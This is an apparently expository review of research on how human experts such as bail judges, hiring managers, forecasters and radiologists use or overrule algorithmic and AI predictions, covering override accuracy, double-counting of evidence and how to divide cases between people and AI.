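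In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used data on New York's bail judges to get partly round the problem. Cases reach these judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. We can take the lenient judge's 90 and have an algorithm detain the ten it considers riskiest. We know the outcomes for the remaining 80 because the lenient judge released them, so we can compare them with the strict judge's 80. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers had to try different assumptions about what would have happened.

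In their simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, strict judges detained extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also relied too much on the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. As with Goldberg's psychologists, a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges.

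A later, more cautious analysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting a model make only the decisions in which judges made such mistakes would have been an improvement. Whether it would have been better to let the model make all the decisions depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

These studies compared judges with algorithms that the judges had never seen. A judge who sees a risk score and only occasionally departs from it might do much better.

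### Bail judges who could overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations about pretrial detention. The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the country to introduce a pretrial risk tool. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention only for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

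Judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released more than half of the people it recommended detaining, and they detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A judge may override an algorithm simply because they prefer to be stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. In this comparison, a judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but uses a different cutoff does as well as the algorithm. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it was fair to assess them on that alone.

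The judges had detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, so the researchers still had to deal with selective labels. They again relied on the more or less random assignment of cases. Among the defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so for those defendants the line didn't have to go far beyond the data. Without random assignment, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how one assumed the detained defendants would have behaved.

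At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The estimate for all defendants, including those the judges detained, was 14.7%. On these figures, the people they released were slightly riskier than the average defendant. Releasing everyone would still have increased misconduct, from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to nearly 15, because the judges released only 83% of defendants.

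Some of these figures are rough. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the released defendants may have been no riskier than average. The share of judges who did better than the algorithm could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about a fifth. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer. It held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It also held separately for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education. A more sophisticated algorithm, trained on the same inputs as the city's tool, would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points and done better than 95% of the judges.

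### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did well, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm from everyone else. At the same release rates, misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm for the first group and 1.5 points lower for the second. Since misconduct averaged 2.4 points higher overall, the second group must have handled roughly a fifth of the cases.

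Sorting people by their results puts some in the better group by luck, but luck can't explain all of the difference here, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The correlation between the two halves was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

The better judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the others. Years of experience, political affiliation, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor made no clear difference. Only a law enforcement background did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

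The better and worse judges also used the recorded inputs in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs, and following either model would have led to nearly the same misconduct rate. Goldberg had found that models of psychologists' judgments usually outperformed the psychologists. The worse judges likewise did less well than the model of their decisions, but the better judges outperformed theirs. Whatever the better judges added to the recorded inputs therefore helped more than the noise in their decisions hurt.

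In this court, most of the information that judges had and the algorithm didn't use was in the written report, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and any warnings from the pretrial officer, for instance that the defendant seemed to be a threat to someone. Judges usually made up their minds from the report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The worse judges were much less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was strongly related to risk. They were more likely than the better judges to release people whose reports included warnings, although the warnings did predict misconduct.

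Twenty-eight of the judges filled in a survey about what mattered to them when they set money bail. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug and alcohol problems and financial resources, while the worse judges put more on demographic facts, mainly race. With so few judges, these differences are only suggestive. When the researchers added the report's other facts to their model of the better judges' decisions, it explained hardly any more of those judges' advantage over the algorithm, so we still don't know much of what the better judges noticed.

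Some of these judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were less likely to demand money and more likely to order supervision or treatment for addiction. If these measures keep people out of trouble, a judge who orders them will see less misconduct even if he or she is no better at telling who is dangerous. The same problem arises with the advisers at Georgia State University, whose successful interventions can look like accurate predictions.

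The clearest evidence of noise is how judges responded to a disturbing case. Sometimes a judge held a hearing for someone who had been arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Such a case gives the judge almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Over the judge's next four shifts, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points, then returned to normal. They fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. The extra people the judges detained were mostly ones the algorithm rated low-risk.

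The worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points and the better judges' rose by 0.2. Each figure has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score in a working court. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature, without payment. From 2017 to 2019, the judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the hearings.

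Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who goes on to offend or by demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The court can observe only the first kind of mistake. However, the number of people who would have stayed out of trouble should be about the same in both halves of the trial, because a random draw divided the cases. If judges release more of these people in one half, they must be demanding bail unnecessarily from fewer of them. The trial can therefore measure the difference in mistakes between the two halves, even though nobody can count all the mistakes in either half.

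The difference was close to zero. The judge's decisions moved towards the score's recommendations, but they became no more accurate. A 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the figures behind this table:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the score recommended bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Cases where the judge demanded bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
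| Cases where the two agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge better at choosing when to overrule it. So far, the trial fits the evidence from the mid-Atlantic city fairly well. But the researchers also estimated that if the court had simply followed the score, it would have demanded bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. They concluded that the judge was preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data could not show whether the judge or the score was better.

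The Wisconsin result may not contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that an algorithm would have beaten most judges, because they compared the two at equal release rates and the Wisconsin study didn't. In Wisconsin, the score recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge working alone demanded it in 25%, and this difference alone could make the score look worse. About a quarter of these defendants were arrested for a new crime, so suppose that 25 out of every 100 would offend if released, and that a court chooses at random whom to ask for bail. If it asks 25 people, it will make about 19 unnecessary demands and release about 19 people who offend, or 38 mistakes in total. If it asks 36, it will make 27 unnecessary demands and release 16 people who offend, or 43 mistakes. The choice is random in both cases, so the extra mistakes come only from asking more people for bail.

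The trial therefore gives good evidence against adopting these recommendations as they stood, but much weaker evidence about whether the judge could tell risky defendants from safe ones better than the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless a county put a very high priority on preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

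The score may also have been a poor one for this county. Griffin, Danser and colleagues reported on the completed trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). They found that people with high scores were only slightly more likely to miss court than people with low ones. New crime followed 28% of the cases in which the court saw the score and 27% of those in which it didn't. The researchers also estimated that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently because of bail. If so, bail decisions based on even perfect predictions could hardly have changed the amount of crime.

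The 2025 analysis also tested Llama 3, an open language model, in place of the judge. The model received the facts behind the score and a prompt describing the decision, and it too required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. It had no past outcomes to learn from and is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so this result is weak evidence about current systems.

### Overrides in prisons, probation and sentencing

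Staff who assess offenders for prisons and probation services often use tools that add up points and assign a risk level, which the assessor can then override. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found 21 studies of this practice, covering eight tools. In the studies that looked separately at offenders whose level an assessor had changed, the tool's original levels had an AUC of .674, compared with .593 for the changed levels.

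Since guessing gives an AUC of .5, the overrides removed nearly half of the tool's advantage over guessing. The effect on a tool's accuracy across all offenders is smaller, because overall accuracy also includes the offenders whose level the assessors did not change.

On average, the overrides made these tools worse, but the figures may somewhat exaggerate the harm. If a higher risk level brings closer supervision, and supervision prevents some crimes, a correct override can look like a false alarm. The assessors may also have known something useful. As with the expert who reported too many broken legs, a judgement can contain information and still do harm when it replaces the formula's answer outright, as an override does.

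Judges may also overrule a risk score for reasons unrelated to prediction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of risk scores for people convicted of serious crimes in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but they were lenient towards young defendants, whose scores were often high. They also used the scores less over time, and public safety didn't improve as hoped. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth is a reason for mercy. That override counts as a mistake when measured by reoffending, even though the judge may have predicted correctly. Mercy towards the young doesn't explain all the overrides in Virginia, however. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges also departed from the recommendations in ways that gave Black defendants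 longer sentences.

Fear of blame is another motive. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge detains someone who would have been harmless. In *Who decides?* (2025), McKay describes how Alex Albright tested the effect of this fear in Kentucky. Judges there already knew whether each defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the state began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Although this gave judges no new information about defendants, they became 50% more likely to release those just below the line between moderate and high risk, and no more or less likely to release those just above it.

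Albright's explanation is that judges could now share the blame with the legislature if something went wrong. If that is right, some of their earlier strictness came from worry about being blamed, and a researcher would have been wrong to take it as evidence that the judges knew something the model did not.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers face selective labels too, because they never see how the applicants they rejected would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers could still hire anyone, and the researchers counted an override whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

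New staff stayed longer after the companies introduced the hiring test. But Angelova and colleagues note that the managers who most often overruled it ended up with worse hires. If managers had mostly acted on good private information, we would expect those hires to have been better.

Some managers might have had weaker applicants, so the study compared managers with similar applicant pools. The study also had data on some of the missing outcomes, because companies sometimes hired a green applicant they had earlier passed over. These people tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. However, the main measure was how long people stayed, and a manager might reasonably accept a shorter stay from someone who works better.

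Doctors' departures from guidelines are similarly puzzling. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Jason Abaluck and others of treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that no measurable difference between patients justified most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' choices were no better than random. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors presumably want the best for their families, so they must believe these departures help. That is some evidence of expertise, though it doesn't show that they are right.

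### Adjusting forecasts of demand

Sales forecasts are easier to evaluate. Customers buy roughly the same amount whatever the company predicted, so the company can later compare actual sales with both the computer's forecast and the planner's adjusted one. The main exception is when a product runs out, because nobody records the sales a shop would have made with more stock.

In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners adjusted a computer's initial forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies, a much better record than the judges or the hiring managers had.

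Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones often made them worse. A planner who cuts a forecast by 40% has probably heard something definite, such as news that a big customer has cancelled an order. Small changes, such as a 3% increase, may just be a reaction to random variation in recent sales, or come from a feeling that a forecast needs human input.

Downward adjustments were also much more likely to help than upward ones, and planners more often moved the forecast the wrong way when they raised it. The researchers attributed this to optimism. Planners work with people who want the product to succeed and have sales targets to defend, so they probably hear good news more easily than bad news and accept it on less evidence. Lowering a forecast disappoints those colleagues, so planners may do it only when they have a solid reason.

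Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could overrule a system that recommended which products to stock. The merchants' overrides lowered profits by about 6% overall. The overrides raised profits for fairly new products whose sales were growing, but lowered them for established products and those in decline.

The system had only a short sales history to learn from for the new products, and a merchant might know what sort of car the part fitted and how many of those cars were reaching the age when the part wears out. The merchants probably knew as much about the old parts, but for a part that had sold for ten years, past sales already reflected most of what they knew.

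### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

A good reason for an override is a particular fact that predicts the outcome and that the model hasn't already taken into account. When the car-parts merchants overruled the system on established products, they mostly relied on information it had already taken into account. The worse judges in the mid-Atlantic city relied on facts that did little to predict risk, such as a missing telephone number, which the algorithm didn't consider.

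Judges get little help in learning which facts matter. A judge who always detains people from other states will never see them come back for trial, and so won't discover that the rule is bad. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released who later got into trouble. That might help judges notice warnings they missed, but it could also make them stricter, since it would show them only one kind of mistake, so they would also need to hear about the people who came back.

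An organisation could also let only people who have overruled the model well in the past continue to do so. Credentials are a poor guide to who those people are, and a record of results takes a long time to build. Over nearly three and a half years, the 62 judges each handled about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With misconduct at around 15%, chance alone can move a judge's rate by about three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average harm from overrides. So even a record of this length can't reliably show whether a particular judge is better than the algorithm. A planner who adjusts hundreds of forecasts a month can build a useful record much sooner.

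Courts could learn faster by having judges record the reason for each override as well as keeping records of people. A court could then pool all the overrides that relied on, say, a missing telephone number or a warning from the pretrial officer. The 62 judges overruled the algorithm nearly 7,000 times in this period, which is enough to test the common reasons one by one. The lenient overrides would be fairly easy to check, because the court could see what those defendants did after release. To check the harsh ones, the court would still have to look at similar defendants who happened to come before a more lenient judge.

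## Why do experts who are shown a model's prediction often fail to gain from it?

A judge who overrules a risk score may know something about the defendant, or may want to show mercy or avoid blame, and court records rarely show which. Experiments can better separate the effects of information and motive because researchers control what each expert sees. When researchers did this with radiologists, extra facts about the patients improved the diagnoses, but an AI system's predictions did not on average, even though the system was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

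### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists looked at chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers decided at random whether they also saw the AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

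The history contained the treating doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. It was private information because the AI system used only the X-ray. A history can resolve an ambiguity in the image. For example, a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, it is more likely to be blood, which raises the probability of cancer.

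Some radiologists saw different patients in each of the four conditions. Others saw the same patients in all four, with at least two weeks between readings, and a third group read each X-ray without the AI's predictions and then again with them. The repeated readings let the researchers see how a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changed.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai. The specialists gave probabilities, and a condition counted as present if their average was above 50%. The panel also saw the clinical history, so if specialists rely on histories more than they should, the radiologists who had the history would seem more accurate than they were. The main results held under several other standards, including one based on the other participants' readings.

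The AI system, CheXpert, dates from 2019, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. But it was accurate enough to test how people use predictions that are better than their own. On the two broad conditions in the main analysis, its AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists.

Seeing the history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the panel's verdicts, but seeing the AI's predictions had no significant effect on this gap. The predictions did influence the radiologists, bringing their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the predictions than without them.

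The radiologists had plenty to gain from the AI's predictions. When the researchers used a formula to combine the radiologists' unaided judgements with those predictions, the AUC rose to 0.88, so each had something to add to the other. Before starting, the radiologists had also read about the system's accuracy, learned that it used only the X-ray and looked at 50 examples of its predictions. Only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Paying some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

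The average effect was close to zero because gains in some cases cancelled losses in others. The radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but got worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also tended to improve when they had been unsure, and to get worse when they had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the predictions. Neither experience nor accuracy without the predictions reliably indicated which radiologists would improve, much as credentials had failed to identify the better bail judges. In a later study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

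### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Someone who combines information correctly can't expect to lose by getting more of it, since they can always ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have been making mistakes when they combined the predictions with their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues describe these mistakes with a model of how people revise odds. A probability of 75%, for instance, means odds of 3 to 1. The model is:

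log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI is to give this prediction if the patient has the condition than if not. For someone who reasons perfectly, b and d are both 1, so the person multiplies their own odds by the strength of the evidence. The researchers estimated that the radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. At that value of b, evidence that should triple the odds raises them by only about a third.

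Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its information, but on its own it shouldn't make decisions worse. The radiologist adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, which is still better than not adjusting. So this mistake can't explain why the radiologists did worse when the AI was unsure.

Experts can also make the mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own. Suppose half of a group of patients have a condition, and a certain shadow is three times as common on the X-rays of patients who have it as on those of patients who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. If the AI also reports 75% based on the same shadow, it has added no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 75%. But a radiologist who treats the report as fresh evidence will triple the odds again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. Among patients with the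 shadow, this raises the mean squared error of the radiologist's predictions from about 0.19 to 0.21, even though the AI's report was correct.

The same mistake can move an expert's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has studied the X-ray thinks this patient has a 60% chance of having it. The AI's estimate is 30%. Because that is above 20%, it looks like mild evidence for the condition, and a radiologist who treats it as independent of their own reading will go up to 72%. But when an X-ray looks this worrying to a radiologist, the AI usually gives a high estimate too. An estimate of only 30% therefore suggests that the X-ray is less worrying than it looked, and the radiologist should go below 60%.

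The radiologists made this kind of mistake. After seeing an AI prediction between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, although the best use of the prediction would have lowered them. To check the explanation, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. They then measured how seeing the prediction had changed the gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict. That gap averaged 0.22 over the whole experiment.

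| If the radiologist treats the prediction as independent | Share of readings | Change in the gap after seeing the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The predictions helped a lot in a quarter of the readings and did a little harm in the rest, so the net benefit was almost zero.

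The estimates of b and d depend on a statistical model that the researchers hadn't registered in advance. The model assumes that the probabilities a radiologist gave without the AI capture everything the radiologist saw that overlaps with the AI's evidence. The finding that uncertain predictions did harm comes directly from the experiment and doesn't depend on this assumption.

The harm from double counting depends on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models people who treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence but make no other mistake. When the overlap is small, they still gain from seeing the prediction. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and a strong one makes them better. When it is large, showing them the prediction is never best, and either the person or the AI should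 decide alone. If people keep making this mistake, an AI that is good enough should decide alone whatever the overlap.

### Dividing the cases instead

If radiologists use an AI's predictions badly, a hospital could instead divide the cases between the radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues worked out which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. The results below are for cloudy areas in the lungs, and those for other conditions were similar.

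If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should read nearly all the X-rays, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the radiologist's fee. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should read more of them, up to about 51% of the total. The AI should read the cases in which its confidence is high, where it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction. Radiologists should read the uncertain cases, mostly without seeing its prediction. Compared with having unaided radiologists read everything, the most accurate division of cases led to fewer costly mistakes and saved $4.90 per patient.

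The best arrangement would be quite different if radiologists combined the evidence perfectly. Even if each missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI would still read 21% of the X-rays alone, because the radiologist's decision on those would always match the AI's. Radiologists who could see the AI's prediction would read the rest. The case for keeping radiologists and AI apart therefore comes from radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence, and better training might weaken it.

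The calculation also treats one condition at a time. In practice, radiologists may need to check a single X-ray for several conditions, and the AI's predictions may be more certain for some than for others. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult ones.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a division of this kind on a different task. Untrained people recruited online judged whether statements were true or false, with or without an assessment from GPT-4o, then a leading language model. The best arrangement again gave the AI the cases in which it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's assessment in the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

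These participants also responded too little to the AI, but this time because they were too confident in their own judgement. They gave the AI's assessments about the right weight. If that is the problem, people need to learn how accurate they are themselves, and telling them how accurate the AI is won't help much. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best division of work between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. However, the participants were laypeople checking facts, and a radiologist who has the patient's history may have more to add.

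### How typical are the radiologists?

Experiments on other tasks have mostly given similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

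The radiologists did worse than this average suggests, because they gained nothing even over working alone. But comparing the combination with whichever of the people or the AI did better alone assumes that an organisation knows in advance which that will be. In a small experiment, part of the difference between them may also be due to luck.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where the AI did better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI. Where people did better alone, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 compared with the people. One set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues shows both patterns with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants:

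| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. When identifying birds, people could often see when the AI was wrong.

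The bird result also shows that a person doesn't need private information to improve on an AI, since both had the same photograph. People and the AI made different mistakes, and in many cases people could tell whether the mistake was the AI's or their own. But the meta-analysis didn't compare experiments where people had private information with those where they didn't, so we can't use its average to estimate how much an expert who knows something extra would add.

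The result also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of answers, the person and the AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as text or an image, the two together did 0.19 standard deviations better, though that gain could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

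Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten of the studies had conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. With that feedback, person and model together did better than the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations, and without it they did worse by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

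Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, but this estimate is uncertain and based on only 24 results. An explanation may sound convincing even when the AI is wrong, and people need to see some outcomes to learn which explanations to trust.

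This is a reasonable objection to using the meta-analysis to judge what people can do. But no study in the set varied the feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback is also hardest to provide in some of the professions that need it most. A radiologist often can't learn whether a reading was correct, for the same reason that Agarwal and colleagues had to rely on a panel.

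### The same weight for every case

Even someone who gives a model's predictions the right weight on average may give them the wrong weight in most individual cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to average their own prediction with the model's, using roughly the same weights every time, whether or not they have information that the model lacks.

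Suppose a manager always averages the algorithm's forecast with their own. For one product, the algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, but the manager has just heard that a competitor has closed, which will add 40. The manager predicts 140, so the average is 120, which leaves out half of the added sales. For another product, the algorithm also predicts 100, but the manager predicts 80, based only on a feeling. The average is 90, so the feeling has added an error of 10 units. The manager has followed the algorithm too closely for the first product and not closely enough for the second.

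The earlier formula for the best weight, Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(noise)), shows why no fixed weight can solve this. The best weight is close to 1 when the manager knows about the competitor, because U is then large, and it falls to zero when the manager knows nothing extra, because U is zero. A fixed weight of a quarter or a half can therefore be the best single choice across hundreds of products and still be wrong for nearly all of them.

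In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight for every product, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced the error by 25%, presumably because people could tell which of their own facts the algorithm had already used.

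A third experiment discouraged people from averaging. Participants were told to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it using only their private information. This cut the error by 34%. In the example, the manager would add 40 units for the competitor's closure and leave the other forecast at 100. This keeps the manager's general feeling about sales out of the forecast, since that feeling is mostly a noisier version of information the algorithm already uses.

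The radiology experiment suggests that this remedy may be harder to apply in some professions. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, but they still treated its predictions as independent of their own. A manager can think of a competitor's closure as a separate fact and estimate its effect, whereas a radiologist who has read an X-ray with the patient's cough in mind may not be able to say how much of their judgement came from the cough and how much from the image.

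### A rational person who doesn't know how good the AI is

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that even someone who reasons perfectly may be unable to guarantee a gain from an AI's predictions without knowing how good they are. People often don't know this. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of possible experiments in an afternoon, but would have to run the experiments to find out how often it was right.

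If the person knows how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, any information in them that the person lacks can improve the forecast, at least a little. Byun and Wilder then suppose that the person knows everything relevant except how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. They look for a way of using the AI that improves the person's forecasts under every possibility the person considers realistic.

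Experts can struggle to use an AI's prediction because it can be evidence about both the true figure and the error in their own forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects 50 and the AI predicts 70, which is higher than the forecaster thought it would predict. This might mean that the true figure is higher than 50. But if the forecaster and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, an unusually high prediction from the AI may be a sign that the forecaster's own figure is also too high and should be lowered. A forecaster who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't be sure that moving in either direction will help.

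Let Y be the outcome, H the person's prediction and A the AI's. Byun and Wilder scale H so that, without the AI, the person's best forecast is simply H. For forecasts judged by mean squared error, the person is guaranteed a gain if and only if:

γ < δ × Var(H | Y) / Var(H)

Here δ is the lowest value the person thinks possible for Cov(A, Y), which measures how closely the AI's predictions track the truth. γ is the highest value they think possible for Cov(H, A | Y), which measures how far the person and the AI share errors. The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in the person's own predictions that is unrelated to the truth.

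In words, the errors the person and the AI share must be small compared with the AI's minimum usefulness and the person's inaccuracy. If their errors are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative. The person then only needs to believe that the AI is better than useless by some definite amount.

When the forecaster's and the AI's errors go in the same direction, good forecasters find it hardest to gain from the AI. If a forecaster's predictions correlate .80 with the outcomes, 36% of their variation is error, and with a δ of 0.5, γ must be below 0.18. At a correlation of .95, only about 10% is error, and γ must be below about 0.05. A poor forecaster can tolerate more shared error because there is more for the AI to correct. Byun and Wilder regard this as closer to automation than complementarity, because the reason for using the AI is that the person is weak.

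This is a strict standard, because the person must gain under every possibility, including the most pessimistic. Someone willing to act on a best guess may still do better with the AI on average. A company with a few hundred past cases can check how well the AI did, so it doesn't need such a guarantee.

Byun and Wilder also measured the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5, a language model. They used 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and people's predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation was .963 for the future events and .216 for the survey experiments. Both are positive, which makes it harder for people to gain from the model's predictions.

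The higher figure probably overstates how similar GPT-5's reasoning is to people's. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so errors about yes-or-no events correlate even if the forecasters used quite different evidence. The human forecasts in this dataset were also poor before the researchers adjusted them. Their mean squared error was 0.514, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. A simple rescaling reduced the error to 0.154.

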